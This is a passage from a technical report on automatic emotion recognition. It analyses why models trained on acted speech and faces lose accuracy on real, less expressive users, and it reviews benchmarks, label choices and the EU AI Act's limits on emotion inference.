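The starting score looks high. A conventional recogniser that the benchmark uses for comparison scored 76.6 on CREMA-D and about 33 on MELD, a gap of 44 points. Qwen2-Audio's developers haven't disclosed its training data, which may include some of these clips. The datasets also differ, since CREMA-D has six classes, labelled by intended emotion, while MELD has seven, labelled by perceived emotion. However, the people in MELD are television actors, so a model could easily lose more accuracy with customers or patients.

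The other acted and natural pairs give a wide range of answers:

| Acted / natural | A→A | R→R | A→R | Signal loss | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D / MELD | 91.1 | 39.3 | 30.7 | 51.8 | 8.6 |
| CREMA-D / MSP-Podcast | 91.1 | 29.2 | 25.8 | 61.9 | 3.4 |
| IEMOCAP / MELD | 82.4 | 39.3 | 24.7 | 43.1 | 14.6 |
| IEMOCAP / MSP-Podcast | 82.4 | 29.2 | 31.5 | 53.2 | −2.3 |

The largest transfer loss, 14.6 points, occurred because the IEMOCAP training set covers four emotions and lacks three that the model had to recognise in MELD (disgust, fear and surprise).

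In the last row, surprisingly, a model trained on actors recognised emotion in podcasts better than one trained on podcasts. The transfer loss is therefore negative, which means that R→R isn't the best score possible on the real data. The model trained on MELD did better still on podcasts, at 34.1. With 34.1 as the reference, the signal loss falls from 53.2 to 48.3 and the transfer loss becomes 2.6. A developer should therefore use the best score that any model reaches on the users' data as the reference. Measured signal loss is an upper estimate, because it falls whenever someone trains a better model.

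The training recipe also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues adjusted under 0.15 per cent of the weights and left the audio encoder unchanged. With the same recipe, a second model, Audio Flamingo 3, did worse on MELD after training on MELD than with no fine-tuning, so its R→R score is very weak evidence of how much emotion the clips contain.

### Anger in podcasts and customer calls

The comparison by Kawaoto and colleagues avoids several of these distortions. They used IEMOCAP as the acted set and MSP-Podcast as the natural one, with the same four labels (angry, happy, neutral and sad). They also drew a subset of MSP-Podcast with as many clips of each emotion as IEMOCAP, in total 4,470 for training and 1,061 for testing. The model, a speech encoder called Wav2Vec 2.0, was given only the audio, without a transcript.

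| Test | A→A | R→R | A→R | Signal loss | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, matched podcasts | 74.5 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 27.1 | 9.3 |
| F1 for anger, matched podcasts | 78.1 | 53.9 | 41.8 | 24.2 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy, natural mix | 74.5 | 38.7 | 40.9 | 35.8 | −2.2 |
| F1 for anger, natural mix | 78.1 | 26.2 | 19.4 | 51.9 | 6.8 |

The accuracy figures average over the four classes, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The model beat guessing by about 49 points on actors and 13 points on podcasts, so its advantage shrank by roughly three-quarters.

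On the matched podcasts, about three-quarters of the drop in accuracy is signal loss. The transfer loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain because sampling error with this many test clips gives a range of about 5 to 14 points. A second encoder, HuBERT, gave a similar split, with 29.7 points of signal loss and 6.1 of transfer loss. Recording quality remains a possible cause, since podcasts vary in microphones and editing far more than one laboratory's recordings do.

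For anger, transfer loss makes up a third of the drop. Recordings of real users may therefore improve an anger detector more than a developer would expect from the overall accuracy.

The two lower rows show how much the mix of emotions matters. Only 8 per cent of the training clips in the natural mix were angry, compared with 20 per cent in the matched subset. As a result, accuracy on podcasts fell from 47.4 to 38.7. Training on actors looked slightly better than training on podcasts, but the acted clips had the advantage of being balanced. The mix of emotions may also have affected the MSP-Podcast scores in the Qwen2-Audio results.

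The F1 for anger fell further, from 53.9 to 26.2, partly because angry clips were also rarer in the test. There were only 65 of them, so a single score for anger is unreliable. An extra round of training on the acted clips, with automatically generated labels, raised the model's F1 for anger in the natural mix from 19.4 to 47.8.

Adding a transcript reduced the loss. With both audio and text, the three accuracy scores on matched clips were 71.7, 49.2 and 43.3, which gives a signal loss of 22.5 and a transfer loss of 5.9. The transcript raised accuracy on podcasts and slightly lowered it on actors.

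Kawaoto and colleagues then tested their models on six real calls to an IT help desk. One person labelled the 298 utterances and a second checked the labels. They classed 283 as neutral, 8 as happy and 7 as angry. Of all the recordings, these calls are the closest to what a call-centre product would handle.

When trained only on actors, the audio model labelled 222 of the 283 neutral utterances and all seven angry ones as happy.

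The model trained on podcasts in their natural mix did much better on the neutral utterances, labelling 277 of them correctly, but it also labelled all seven angry utterances neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would also have missed every angry utterance, yet it would have been right 95 per cent of the time on these calls.

Seven cases are too few to establish how often either model misses anger. Detecting none of the seven is compatible with a true detection rate as high as about 40 per cent, and the utterances came from only six conversations. No model was trained on help-desk calls, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to signal loss and how much to transfer loss.

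### Spontaneous faces

The evidence on faces is less complete, because the main tests used finished commercial products without retraining them. In the most recent, *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026), researchers at University College London tested AFFDEX, which converts facial movements into emotion scores, on 250 spontaneous clips. They took 50 clips for each of five emotions from five collections, in which people mostly watched films chosen to provoke a reaction. They left out anger because the collections held too few examples.

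AFFDEX was right on 34.4 per cent of the clips, where guessing would score 20 per cent. The average hides a very uneven result:

| Emotion | Clips recognised | Share of AFFDEX's readings of this emotion that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 94% | 35.6% |
| Surprise | 24% | 36.4% |
| Disgust | 24% | 29.3% |
| Fear | 16% | 36.4% |
| Sadness | 14% | 70.0% |

The system recognised 47 of the 50 happy clips, but it also labelled 85 of the other 200 as happy. It labelled only 39 of those 200 correctly (19.5 per cent), which is no better than guessing. Nearly all of its advantage over chance came from the happy clips, partly because it labelled more than half of all clips as happy.

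Raised lip corners accounted for about 74 per cent of the total weight behind a happy score. People also smile when they are embarrassed, nervous or being polite, so a rule like this will produce many false readings. But some readings counted as false may have described the face correctly. A film meant to disgust people can make them laugh, and if the label records the emotion the film was meant to produce, a happy score counts as an error.

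An increase of one standard deviation in a clip's resemblance to the textbook expression for its emotion was associated with a 26 per cent rise in accuracy, compared with 7 per cent for the same increase in facial activity of any kind. AFFDEX seems to have had more trouble with emotions shown differently from the textbook expression than with emotions shown weakly. It was also less accurate on women (28.8 per cent) than on men (40.0 per cent).

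These results don't measure the accuracy lost in moving from acted to real data, because AFFDEX's developers had already trained it on a large collection of spontaneous video. The result is more worrying for that reason, since natural training data from other people in other situations didn't produce a reliable system. However, the researchers used version 1.0, and version 2.0 has existed since 2023, so the current product may do better.

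Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) tested eight commercial products on posed and spontaneous facial expressions in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*. They reported that accuracy was consistently lower on spontaneous expressions, though still above chance, and that AFFDEX was one of the stronger performers on them.

People whom Dupré's team asked to judge the same videos were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 48 to 62 per cent for the software, according to Dublin City University's *New research shows artificial intelligence still lags behind humans* (2020). The gap was especially wide for spontaneous expressions. Some of the information the software missed was therefore visible in the videos.

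Human observers give a rough idea of how much signal loss a better model might recover. In the experiment by Cong and colleagues, observers recognised spontaneous expressions much less often than posed ones, so ordinary faces seem to carry less signal. In the voice experiment by Jürgens and colleagues, listeners recognised emotions about as well from the original speakers as from actors. Better models or labels could therefore probably recover a good deal of the 27-point signal loss on podcasts, although the listeners in that experiment heard short, clearly emotional passages from radio interviews, not podcast chat.

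### Speakers the model has heard before

All these calculations start from A→A, and many published values of A→A are too high, usually because of *speaker leakage*, where the same people appear in the training data and the test data. In a typical acted collection, a few actors each perform every emotion. If a developer divides the clips at random, the model can learn how each actor expresses anger and use that to classify the same actor's test clips, an advantage it loses with the unfamiliar speakers in a call centre.

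In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) rebuilt seven models from five published papers and trained each one twice on each of three collections of acted clips. The first time they divided the clips at random, as is common, and the second time they kept the test speakers out of training. Accuracy was lower the second time in all 21 comparisons, by between 6.9 and 63.1 points.

| Model and collection | Speakers shared | Speakers separate | Drop |
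|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec 2.0, EMO-DB (10 speakers) | 96.8 | 89.9 | 6.9 |
| Wav2vec 2.0, RAVDESS (24 speakers) | 84.7 | 70.8 | 14.0 |
| EmoFormer, RAVDESS | 91.5 | 55.2 | 36.3 |
| Convolutional network, SAVEE (4 speakers) | 88.1 | 25.0 | 63.1 |

The last model's accuracy fell from apparently excellent to about 11 points above guessing. SAVEE has only four speakers, so separating them also left the model with very few voices to learn from, which may explain part of the fall. That can't be the full explanation, because EmoFormer, which combines a convolutional network with a transformer, lost 31 points on a fourth collection with 107 speakers.

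Some of the drops have another cause. For four of the seven models, the developers made copies of the clips with altered pitch or speed before dividing them into training and test sets, so a test clip could be a slightly faster version of a training clip. Those four models lost 29 to 63 points. The other three lost 7 to 31, which is a better guide to how much familiar voices alone raise accuracy.

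The wav2vec model lost the least accuracy, possibly because its encoder had already learned from 960 hours of ordinary speech. Baah-Mensah and Owusu acknowledge that one encoder isn't enough to establish this explanation.

Leakage also affects the earlier results. Every speaker in the 2002 study appeared in both the training and test data, and the paper describes its figures as a bit too optimistic for that reason. Zhang and colleagues kept training and test speakers separate in most collections, but split the clips at random where there were fewer than four speakers or the emotions were very unevenly spread among them. A few of the scores in their 66.0 average for acted collections are therefore probably inflated.

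Speaker leakage makes signal loss look larger than it is. On RAVDESS, wav2vec scores 84.7 when the training and test sets share speakers and 70.8 when they don't. If the same model scored 40 on a product's users when trained on actors and 50 when trained on other users, transfer loss would be 10 points in both cases, but signal loss would appear to be 34.7 points with shared speakers and 20.8 with separate speakers. The total drop would be 44.7 points with shared speakers and 30.8 with separate speakers. The difference of about 14 points comes from leakage, not from the move to ordinary users.

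Leakage in the users' recordings distorts the split in the other direction. If the same users appear in both training and test data, and this raises R→R from 50 to 60, signal loss seems to be only 10.8 points and transfer loss 20. The developer would then pay for new recordings expecting to recover 20 points, but gain only 10 with the next customer.

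## Why a model misreads a user who shows little

Signal loss and transfer loss measure how much accuracy is lost, but a developer also needs to know what to fix. A model can fail to detect a user's anger because her cues barely exceed ordinary variation, because it treats her still face as evidence that she is calm, or because it relies on her voice when the anger is in her words. These causes can occur together. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

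### Weaker cues and rarer emotion

A hypothetical anger detector uses a single cue, such as how far a voice rises above its normal loudness. The cue averages 0 in neutral turns and 2 in actors' angry turns, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The detector flags a turn as angry whenever the cue exceeds 1, so it catches 84 per cent of angry turns and wrongly flags 16 per cent of neutral ones.

Now suppose that users show 40 per cent as much as actors, so their angry turns vary around 0.8. The average angry turn then falls below the threshold, and the detector catches only 42 per cent. It still flags 16 per cent of neutral turns, because those have not changed. If anger also falls from half of all turns to 5 per cent, most alarms are false. In 1,000 turns:

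| Cue and base rate | Anger caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cue, 50% angry | 421 of 500 | 79 of 500 | 84% |
| Weak cue, 50% angry | 210 of 500 | 79 of 500 | 73% |
| Strong cue, 5% angry | 42 of 50 | 151 of 950 | 22% |
| Weak cue, 5% angry | 21 of 50 | 151 of 950 | 12% |

The weaker cue halves the share of anger caught, while the lower base rate does most of the damage to the alarms.

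Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. Lowering it to −0.2 brings the share of anger caught back to 84 per cent, but the detector then flags 58 per cent of neutral turns. If 5 per cent of turns are angry, that is about 550 false alarms for every 42 correct ones. At the same rate of anger, the threshold has to be raised to about 3.8 for half of all alarms to be correct, and the detector then catches roughly one angry turn in 800. With the strong cue, a threshold of about 1.9 is enough, and the detector still catches just over half of the anger.

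The usual measure of separation is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen angry turn has a higher cue than a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing gives 0.5. For this detector,

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. The AUC is 0.92 for actors (d = 2) and 0.71 for users (d = 0.8). The threshold doesn't appear in the formula, so moving it can't restore the lost separation. Correcting for the base rate can't either. Nor can multiplying the user's cue by 2.5, because that magnifies the random variation along with the anger.

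Combining n independent cues of equal strength increases d by a factor of √n, so about six cues as weak as this one would match a single strong cue. This is a good reason to use several channels, although movements of the same face, or features of the same voice, are rarely independent.

### A still face taken as evidence

If users keep their faces still whatever they feel, a still face should have almost the same effect on a model's estimate as a missing one. But a model trained on actors learns to treat a still face as evidence against anger. For example, if actors keep their faces still in 5 per cent of angry clips and 50 per cent of other clips, the *likelihood ratio* of a still face is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1, which is strong evidence against anger. If users keep their faces still in 80 per cent of angry turns and 90 per cent of others, the ratio is 0.89, which is hardly evidence at all.

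If face and voice vary independently within each state, Bayes' rule becomes

odds of anger = prior odds × voice ratio × face ratio

Suppose that one turn in five is angry (prior odds of 1:4) and that the user's tense voice is four times as common in angry turns as in others:

| Treatment of the still face | Calculation | Probability of anger |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio learned from actors | 1/4 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 9% |
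| Correct ratio for users | 1/4 × 4 × 0.89 = 0.89 | 47% |
| Face ignored | 1/4 × 4 = 1 | 50% |

A model gets nearly the right answer if it ignores the face, but a very wrong one if it interprets the face as if the user were as expressive as the actors. The voice ratio would have to be 40, not 4, for the actor-trained model to get back to 50 per cent.

The effect on a product can be hard to spot. Suppose the voice ratio of 4 arises because 80 per cent of angry turns and 20 per cent of other turns sound tense, and the product raises an alert when the probability of anger exceeds 40 per cent. In 1,000 user turns:

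| Channels used | Angry turns flagged | Other turns flagged | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 50% |
| Voice and face, trained on actors | 32 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 67% |

Once facial input is added, the system detects anger only in turns where the user's face moves. The angry turns it misses include 128 that the voice alone would have caught. Its alerts are more precise, however, so a developer who mainly watches false alarms would count the change as an improvement.

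In the closest published case for video, the roles of face and voice are reversed. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) describes a person with a sad, disappointed face and a deliberately composed voice, whom the multimodal model Emotion-LLaMA misread. Across that benchmark, models relied too heavily on sound when sound and picture conflicted. The researchers attribute this to a large imbalance between the number of audio tokens and the number of video tokens. *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025) reports the same preference for sound, even though sound was not the more reliable channel overall. It also finds that combining channels did not clearly beat using the best single one.

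Both results show that models can give a channel the wrong weight, but they don't establish that actors' expressive faces are the cause. Many of the test clips also contain two contradictory signals rather than one signal and one quiet channel. Experiments with emotionally neutral words, described below, come closer to the quiet-channel case.

### Relying on the wrong channel

Because scripted lines stay the same across emotions, a model trained only on scripted clips has no reason to use the words.

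Suppose a caller says "this is the third time I've rung" in a level voice that gives no hint of her mood. Complaints like this occur in 30 per cent of real callers' angry turns and 2 per cent of their other turns. If 50 of 1,000 turns are angry, 15 angry turns and 19 others will contain such a complaint, so a turn with one has a 44 per cent chance of being angry. In scripted clips, each sentence is equally common in every emotion, so a model trained on them leaves its estimate at the base rate of 5 per cent. A model that relied only on words would flag all 34 complaints but miss the other 35 angry turns, however angry they sounded.

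Zhang and colleagues found signs of this difference between collections when they varied the instructions to speech language models they had not fine-tuned. In one version, the model had to transcribe the speech before choosing an emotion, which draws attention to the words. This usually lowered macro-F1 on acted collections, with drops on 22 of 28 for Qwen2-Audio and 25 of 28 for Audio Flamingo 3. Qwen2-Audio's score on the scripted CREMA-D fell from 66.2 to 19.5.

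Transcribing first helped Qwen2-Audio on six of the seven natural collections, though sometimes only slightly (from 26.0 to 28.1 on MELD). Audio Flamingo 3 did worse on all seven when it transcribed first, so a model doesn't necessarily benefit from the words in natural speech. Audio Flamingo 3 did best with the plainest instruction on 25 of the 35 collections, and it may handle longer instructions poorly.

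On eNTERFACE, an exception among the acted collections, transcribing first raised Qwen2-Audio's score from 40.1 to 60.3. The sentences in eNTERFACE were written to express particular emotions, as Jing and Laban (2026) explain in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*. OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5 identified 82 per cent of those emotions from the transcript alone, compared with 60 per cent on MELD. The benefit of transcribing first depends on whether the words vary with the emotion, and they can in acted recordings too.

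Training a model to transcribe speech can weaken its recognition of emotion. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), adding spoken words paired with their transcripts to a model's training raised its keyword recognition by 76 points but lowered its emotion recognition from 34.8 to 21.1 per cent. Brief further training on CREMA-D, where the words don't reveal the emotion, raised emotion recognition to between 51 and 54 per cent and lowered keyword accuracy by about five points. The emotion test used RAVDESS, which is acted speech like CREMA-D, so the recovery may not extend to less expressive speakers.

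### The LISTEN benchmark

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a benchmark to separate the use of words from the use of tone. LISTEN has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions:

- neutral words in an emotional voice
- words and voice that express the same emotion
- words and voice that conflict, mostly sarcasm from television
- sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs

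Where there are words, each model answers from the transcript, from the recording and from both together. Five of the six models tested accept sound. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Neutral words: recording | Neutral words: recording and transcript | Matching: transcript | Matching: recording | Conflicting: recording | No words: recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 15.7 |
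| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 24.6 | 36.6 | 30.7 | 35.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 25.3 | 38.7 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 19.8 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 22.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |
| Most common answer every time | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

The clips with neutral words come from acted collections, including CREMA-D. A conventional recogniser trained for the task scores about 77 on CREMA-D, so weak vocal cues don't explain scores of 35 or below.

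Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell from 34.0 to 19.8 when it was given the transcript along with the recording, even though the transcript only repeated neutral words the model could already hear. This is the still-face error with neutral words in place of the face. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher with the transcript, but its answers also clustered on "neutral" when the words were neutral.

Chen, Guo and colleagues check how much of each score could come from a habit of giving certain answers. If a model gives answer i in a share p(i) of cases, and that answer is correct in a share q(i), then a model with the same habits and no sensitivity to the input would score

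expected accuracy = Σ p(i) × q(i)

On recordings with neutral words, Qwen2.5-Omni would be expected to score 10.9 per cent from habit alone, so its actual score of 34.0 per cent reflects real use of the voice. On conflicting clips, the expected score is 29.5 per cent and the actual score is 38.5 per cent, so most of that score could come from habit. Models tended to label these clips "ridicule" or "frustration" regardless of the particular emotion.

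The audio models were poor at recognising emotion from transcripts as well as from the voice. Even when the words and the voice expressed the same emotion, no model scored above 39 per cent from the text. The researchers therefore go a little too far in concluding that the models rely largely on the words rather than on how they are spoken.

### Newer models

The strongest recent models make more use of the voice. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured this for 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro with two comparisons:

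- accuracy with the original recording minus accuracy with a synthetic voice reading the same words
- accuracy with transcript and recording minus accuracy with the transcript alone

They call each difference a *recording gain*. On questions about a recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion, accent or surroundings, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.3 per cent, with gains of 27.7 and 23.8 points. The open models averaged 46.7 per cent, with gains of 9.8 and 8.0. These averages combine emotion with other subjects, so they don't show how well Gemini recognises emotion.

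Models still have difficulty with small changes in a voice, which may be all that a quiet user provides. In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) altered one property of a short spoken sentence, such as its pitch, loudness or speed, and asked people and models whether it had increased or decreased. People were right 94 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and four open models stayed close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, with a best average of 51.8. A model that fails at this task is unlikely to notice a slight tightening in someone's voice, although recognising emotion is a different task.

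Information about how a user speaks often reaches the model but has little effect on its answer. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad, confused and whispered. The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict the style from a model's internal numbers. Probes on the audio encoders were 82 to 85 per cent accurate. When asked to describe the tone, three of the models were right 20, 23 and 54 per cent of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because only the probes had labelled examples to learn from.

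The best of the three, Qwen2.5-Omni, recognised 94 per cent of whispered clips and 85 per cent of laughing ones, but only 44 per cent of happy, 30 per cent of sad and 4 per cent of confused ones. It did best on the styles that sound least like ordinary speech. A quiet user's happiness or confusion will usually sound much closer to ordinary speech than a whisper does.

Neutral words still lead many models to answer "neutral" when the voice is emotional. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026), Chen, Ho and colleagues combined sentences from Reddit with synthetic voices that copied the tone of CREMA-D's actors, then asked four models to identify both the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words. When the voice was emotional and the words were neutral, no model got both right in more than 8 per cent of cases for any emotion, and the models usually called both neutral.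 Human listeners recognised the intended emotion in 65 per cent of a sample. They also tended to hear weak vocal cues as neutral, so some clips were hard for people too.

Fine-tuning three of the models on this data raised their accuracy on the voice from 36–43 per cent to 75–78 per cent. On clips from LISTEN, their accuracy changed much less, from a 3.5-point loss to a 5.5-point gain. The models had learned to use the synthetic voices much better than the voices in LISTEN.

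A mismatch between words and voice can cause errors even in a model that uses both. Jing and Laban scored the mismatch by rating the words and the voice on scales of pleasantness, energy and control and measuring the distance between the two sets of ratings, so a flat voice with strongly emotional words can count as a mismatch. For GPT-audio-1.5, an increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of an error by 15 to 25 per cent on acted, television and spontaneous speech. Two other models showed no clear effect on the television or spontaneous speech. On television dialogue, giving GPT-audio-1.5 the sound as well as the transcript lowered its accuracy from 59.7 to 58.0 per cent with one prompt and from 60.6 to 54.0 per cent with another. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) also reports lower accuracy when tone and words conflict in encoders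 that are not language models, including one built specifically for emotion.

A dialogue system can recognise an emotion and still not act on it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two Qwen3.5-Omni systems in simulated calls with synthetic voices. In one call, an emergency dispatcher phones back a caller who cries while insisting that nothing is wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five runs, although three of them reliably detected the distress when asked directly.

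When told not to act on the words alone, the systems kept the line open in one of 20 runs. The instruction worked better in a bank call, where they escalated a frightened caller's transfer in 15 of 20 runs. A developer who tests only whether a model can name the caller's emotion could therefore approve a product that does not act on it.

A model that relies on words doesn't always put people who show little at a disadvantage. In the robot study at the start of this report, users' words matched their reported feelings better than their faces did. Such a model may correctly read someone who says plainly what is wrong in a flat voice, but it may misread her if she says "I'm fine" when she isn't.

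### Telling the causes apart

A *confusion matrix* counts how often each true state receives each label, with one row per true state and one column per label. All three causes can move emotional turns into the "neutral" column, so the overall matrix isn't enough to distinguish them. It becomes more useful when the developer divides the turns by how much the face moves and by what the user says:

| Cause | Pattern in the confusion matrix | Test | Result that supports this cause |
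|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cues | More angry turns labelled neutral, with the same share of neutral turns labelled angry | Train and test on recordings of users | The AUC stays low |
| Still face taken as evidence | Fewer anger labels for angry and calm turns alike, mainly when the face is still | Run the model with and without the face | More anger caught in still-faced turns without the face |
| Words ignored | Angry turns missed even when the words make the anger plain | Change the words and keep the voice | The answers hardly change |
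| Tone ignored | Labels follow the wording, so angry turns with plain words become neutral | Keep the words and replace the voice with a synthetic reading | The answers hardly change |

Some matrices fit none of these patterns. For example, the model trained on actors labelled most neutral help-desk turns "happy", perhaps because of the telephone audio or the callers' ordinary voices. A missing label can also cause strange errors, as it did in the robot study.

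Comparing channels is the easiest place to start because it needs no new training. A weak channel adds little, but including it shouldn't make a model less accurate on average if the model weights it correctly. If the model does worse with face and voice together than with voice alone, it is misusing the facial input.

The model's own probabilities reveal how much weight it gives a still face:

implied face ratio = odds of anger with the face / odds without it

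In the example above, the odds are 0.1 with the face and 1 without it, so the implied ratio is 0.1. Counting still faces in labelled user recordings gives the correct ratio, 0.89. This test only works if the model gives sensible answers when the face is absent, which the developer has to check separately.

Replacing a quiet user's voice with a synthetic reading of her words requires a control. If the model's answers don't change, it may be ignoring tone, or her tone may carry almost no information. Repeating the test on clips of expressive actors separates these possibilities. If the model loses accuracy when a synthetic voice replaces the actors' voices, but not when it replaces the user's, the model can use tone but gets little from hers. If its answers stay the same for the actors too, it isn't using tone at all, and the test doesn't establish whether the user's voice is informative. A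 probe trained on labelled recordings of users can help settle that.

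## Choosing what to detect and which data to train on

Before collecting recordings, a developer has to decide what the system should detect. A call centre that wants to pass struggling callers to a human agent needs to know when a conversation is going wrong, but it may not need to know what the caller feels. A caller with a level voice can make the problem clear by asking for the same thing three times.

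### Trouble in communication

After finding that users' voices were much harder to classify than an actor's, Batliner and colleagues proposed in 2002 that developers look for any sign of "trouble in communication" rather than for particular emotions. One reason was that users could become really annoyed without trying to show it, because they believed they were talking to a computer. Another was that by the time a caller is openly furious, it is probably too late to rescue the call.

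Their experiment made trouble easy to locate. The hidden operator repeated the same sequence of failures several times, so a change in a user's reaction probably reflected a change in their attitude to the system. Users repeated themselves 322 times, but never in the opening phase, when the operator was still cooperative.

The researchers tested parts of the idea separately. Prosody alone had picked out oddly spoken words with 73.2 per cent accuracy. In the first test, adding grammatical word classes raised this to 73.7 per cent, and adding dialogue acts (what an utterance does, such as suggesting or rejecting a date) raised it to 74.2 per cent. The gain is small, and it is in detecting oddly spoken words rather than trouble itself.

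The second test added repetitions. Software compared the dates in consecutive turns and marked a repetition when they were nearly the same. When a turn counted as troubled only if at least half its words sounded peculiar, 1,236 of the 2,863 turns qualified. Counting repetitions as well raised the total to 1,496, so about 260 turns contained a repetition even though fewer than half their words sounded peculiar. Batliner and colleagues report that the combined detector found a markedly larger share of the troubled turns. However, the same automatic comparison seems to have produced both the repetition labels and the detector's output, which would guarantee some of the improvement.

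Those 260 turns matter most for quiet users. People who repeated themselves more tended to rephrase less (a correlation of −0.66), so a detector that looks only for repetitions will miss patient callers who keep trying new wording. The researchers planned a detector for rephrasing but had not built it. Current language models can compare the meaning of two turns, so building one should be much easier now.

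In the full design, each detector produces a probability, and the system responds when a weighted combination of these probabilities exceeds a threshold. It might apologise, ask a clarifying question, switch to a simpler dialogue or fetch a human. If losing a customer is expensive, the threshold should be low, even if that causes many false alarms.

This target only covers problems in the conversation. The system may interpret a caller's words correctly while she is furious about her bill, and a depressed patient may chat with a robot without any misunderstanding. Products for these users still have to estimate feelings.

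### The dispute over reading feelings from faces

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence that particular facial movements reveal particular emotions. They raised three objections:

- **Reliability.** People scowl in only about 30 per cent of the cases in which they are angry, so P(scowl | anger) is low.
- **Specificity.** People also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache, so P(anger | scowl) can be low too.
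- **Generalisability.** The links vary between cultures and situations, and researchers have tested too few of either.

*Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019) replied that this evidence mostly concerns six emotions with one standard face each, whereas people express many more states, and blends of them, through voice and posture as well as the face. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used software to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. The sixteen expressions tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sports, and about 70 per cent of these associations held across 12 world regions.

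The second study is good evidence that facial expressions vary with context. It doesn't establish what anyone in the videos felt, because the researchers measured contexts rather than feelings, and their software had learned its categories from human raters. Even a real association across millions of videos can be of little use for one person who hardly moves her face.

A developer can avoid part of the dispute by using the face model only to label movements ("smiling", "brows lowered") and leaving interpretation to a later stage that also uses the person's words and the situation. A developer who claims that the product detects feelings should test that claim against what users say they felt.

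### What EU law forbids

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble lists much the same three objections that Barrett and colleagues raised. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, which include faces and voices but not written text. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions from their voices, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers'. Software that processes both sides of a call would therefore have to exclude the agent's side. A school could not use software that infers pupils' interest from their faces, and tutoring systems that detect confusion could also be banned. The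 medical exception covers treatment and diagnosis, not general monitoring of well-being at work.

Emotion recognition is legal outside these settings, but the Act classes it as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. These rules probably don't apply to a trouble detector that only compares a caller's words from turn to turn, unless it also checks for irritation in the voice.

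### What each kind of label teaches

If the target is an emotion, the labels determine whose version of it the model learns. Take a user who is happy but shows little:

| Label | What the model learns to predict | Likely output for this user |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | What a performer was trying to portray | Whichever emotion actors portray with a similar face or voice |
| Perceived, majority vote | What most observers would say | Neutral |
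| Perceived, all votes | How observers would divide | Mostly neutral, with some chance of happy |
| Self-reported | What she would say she felt | Happy, if any channel carries a trace of it |

Majority voting removes faint signals in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose five listeners label each turn as irritated or neutral, and each has the same independent chance of hearing irritation. The majority label is "irritated" when at least three of them hear it:

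| Chance that a listener hears irritation | Average share of votes for irritation | Turns with the majority label "irritated" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |

A classifier trained in the usual way learns to predict the average label for similar turns. If trained on all the votes, it would give turns in the faintest group a 20 per cent chance of being irritated, but only 6 per cent if trained on majority labels. Majority voting also makes strong expressions look more certain than they are.

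*Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) compared these choices on four English collections. Models trained on every clip and every rating did better than models trained only on clips where the ratings had a majority or a single most common answer. Chou also argues for keeping clips that raters disagree on in the test set. Quiet users' turns are likely to be among these clips, so a test that leaves them out will overestimate accuracy for quiet users.

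Some products need to match the judgement of a particular person, such as a nurse who knows the patient. Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, trained a model to predict the ratings of each of 1,998 podcast annotators. They then used a small set of clips labelled by a new annotator to find the known annotator whose predicted ratings matched best. This worked significantly better than other ways of using the model without retraining. The method adapts the system to the person judging, but adds no information about a speaker whom everyone finds hard to read.

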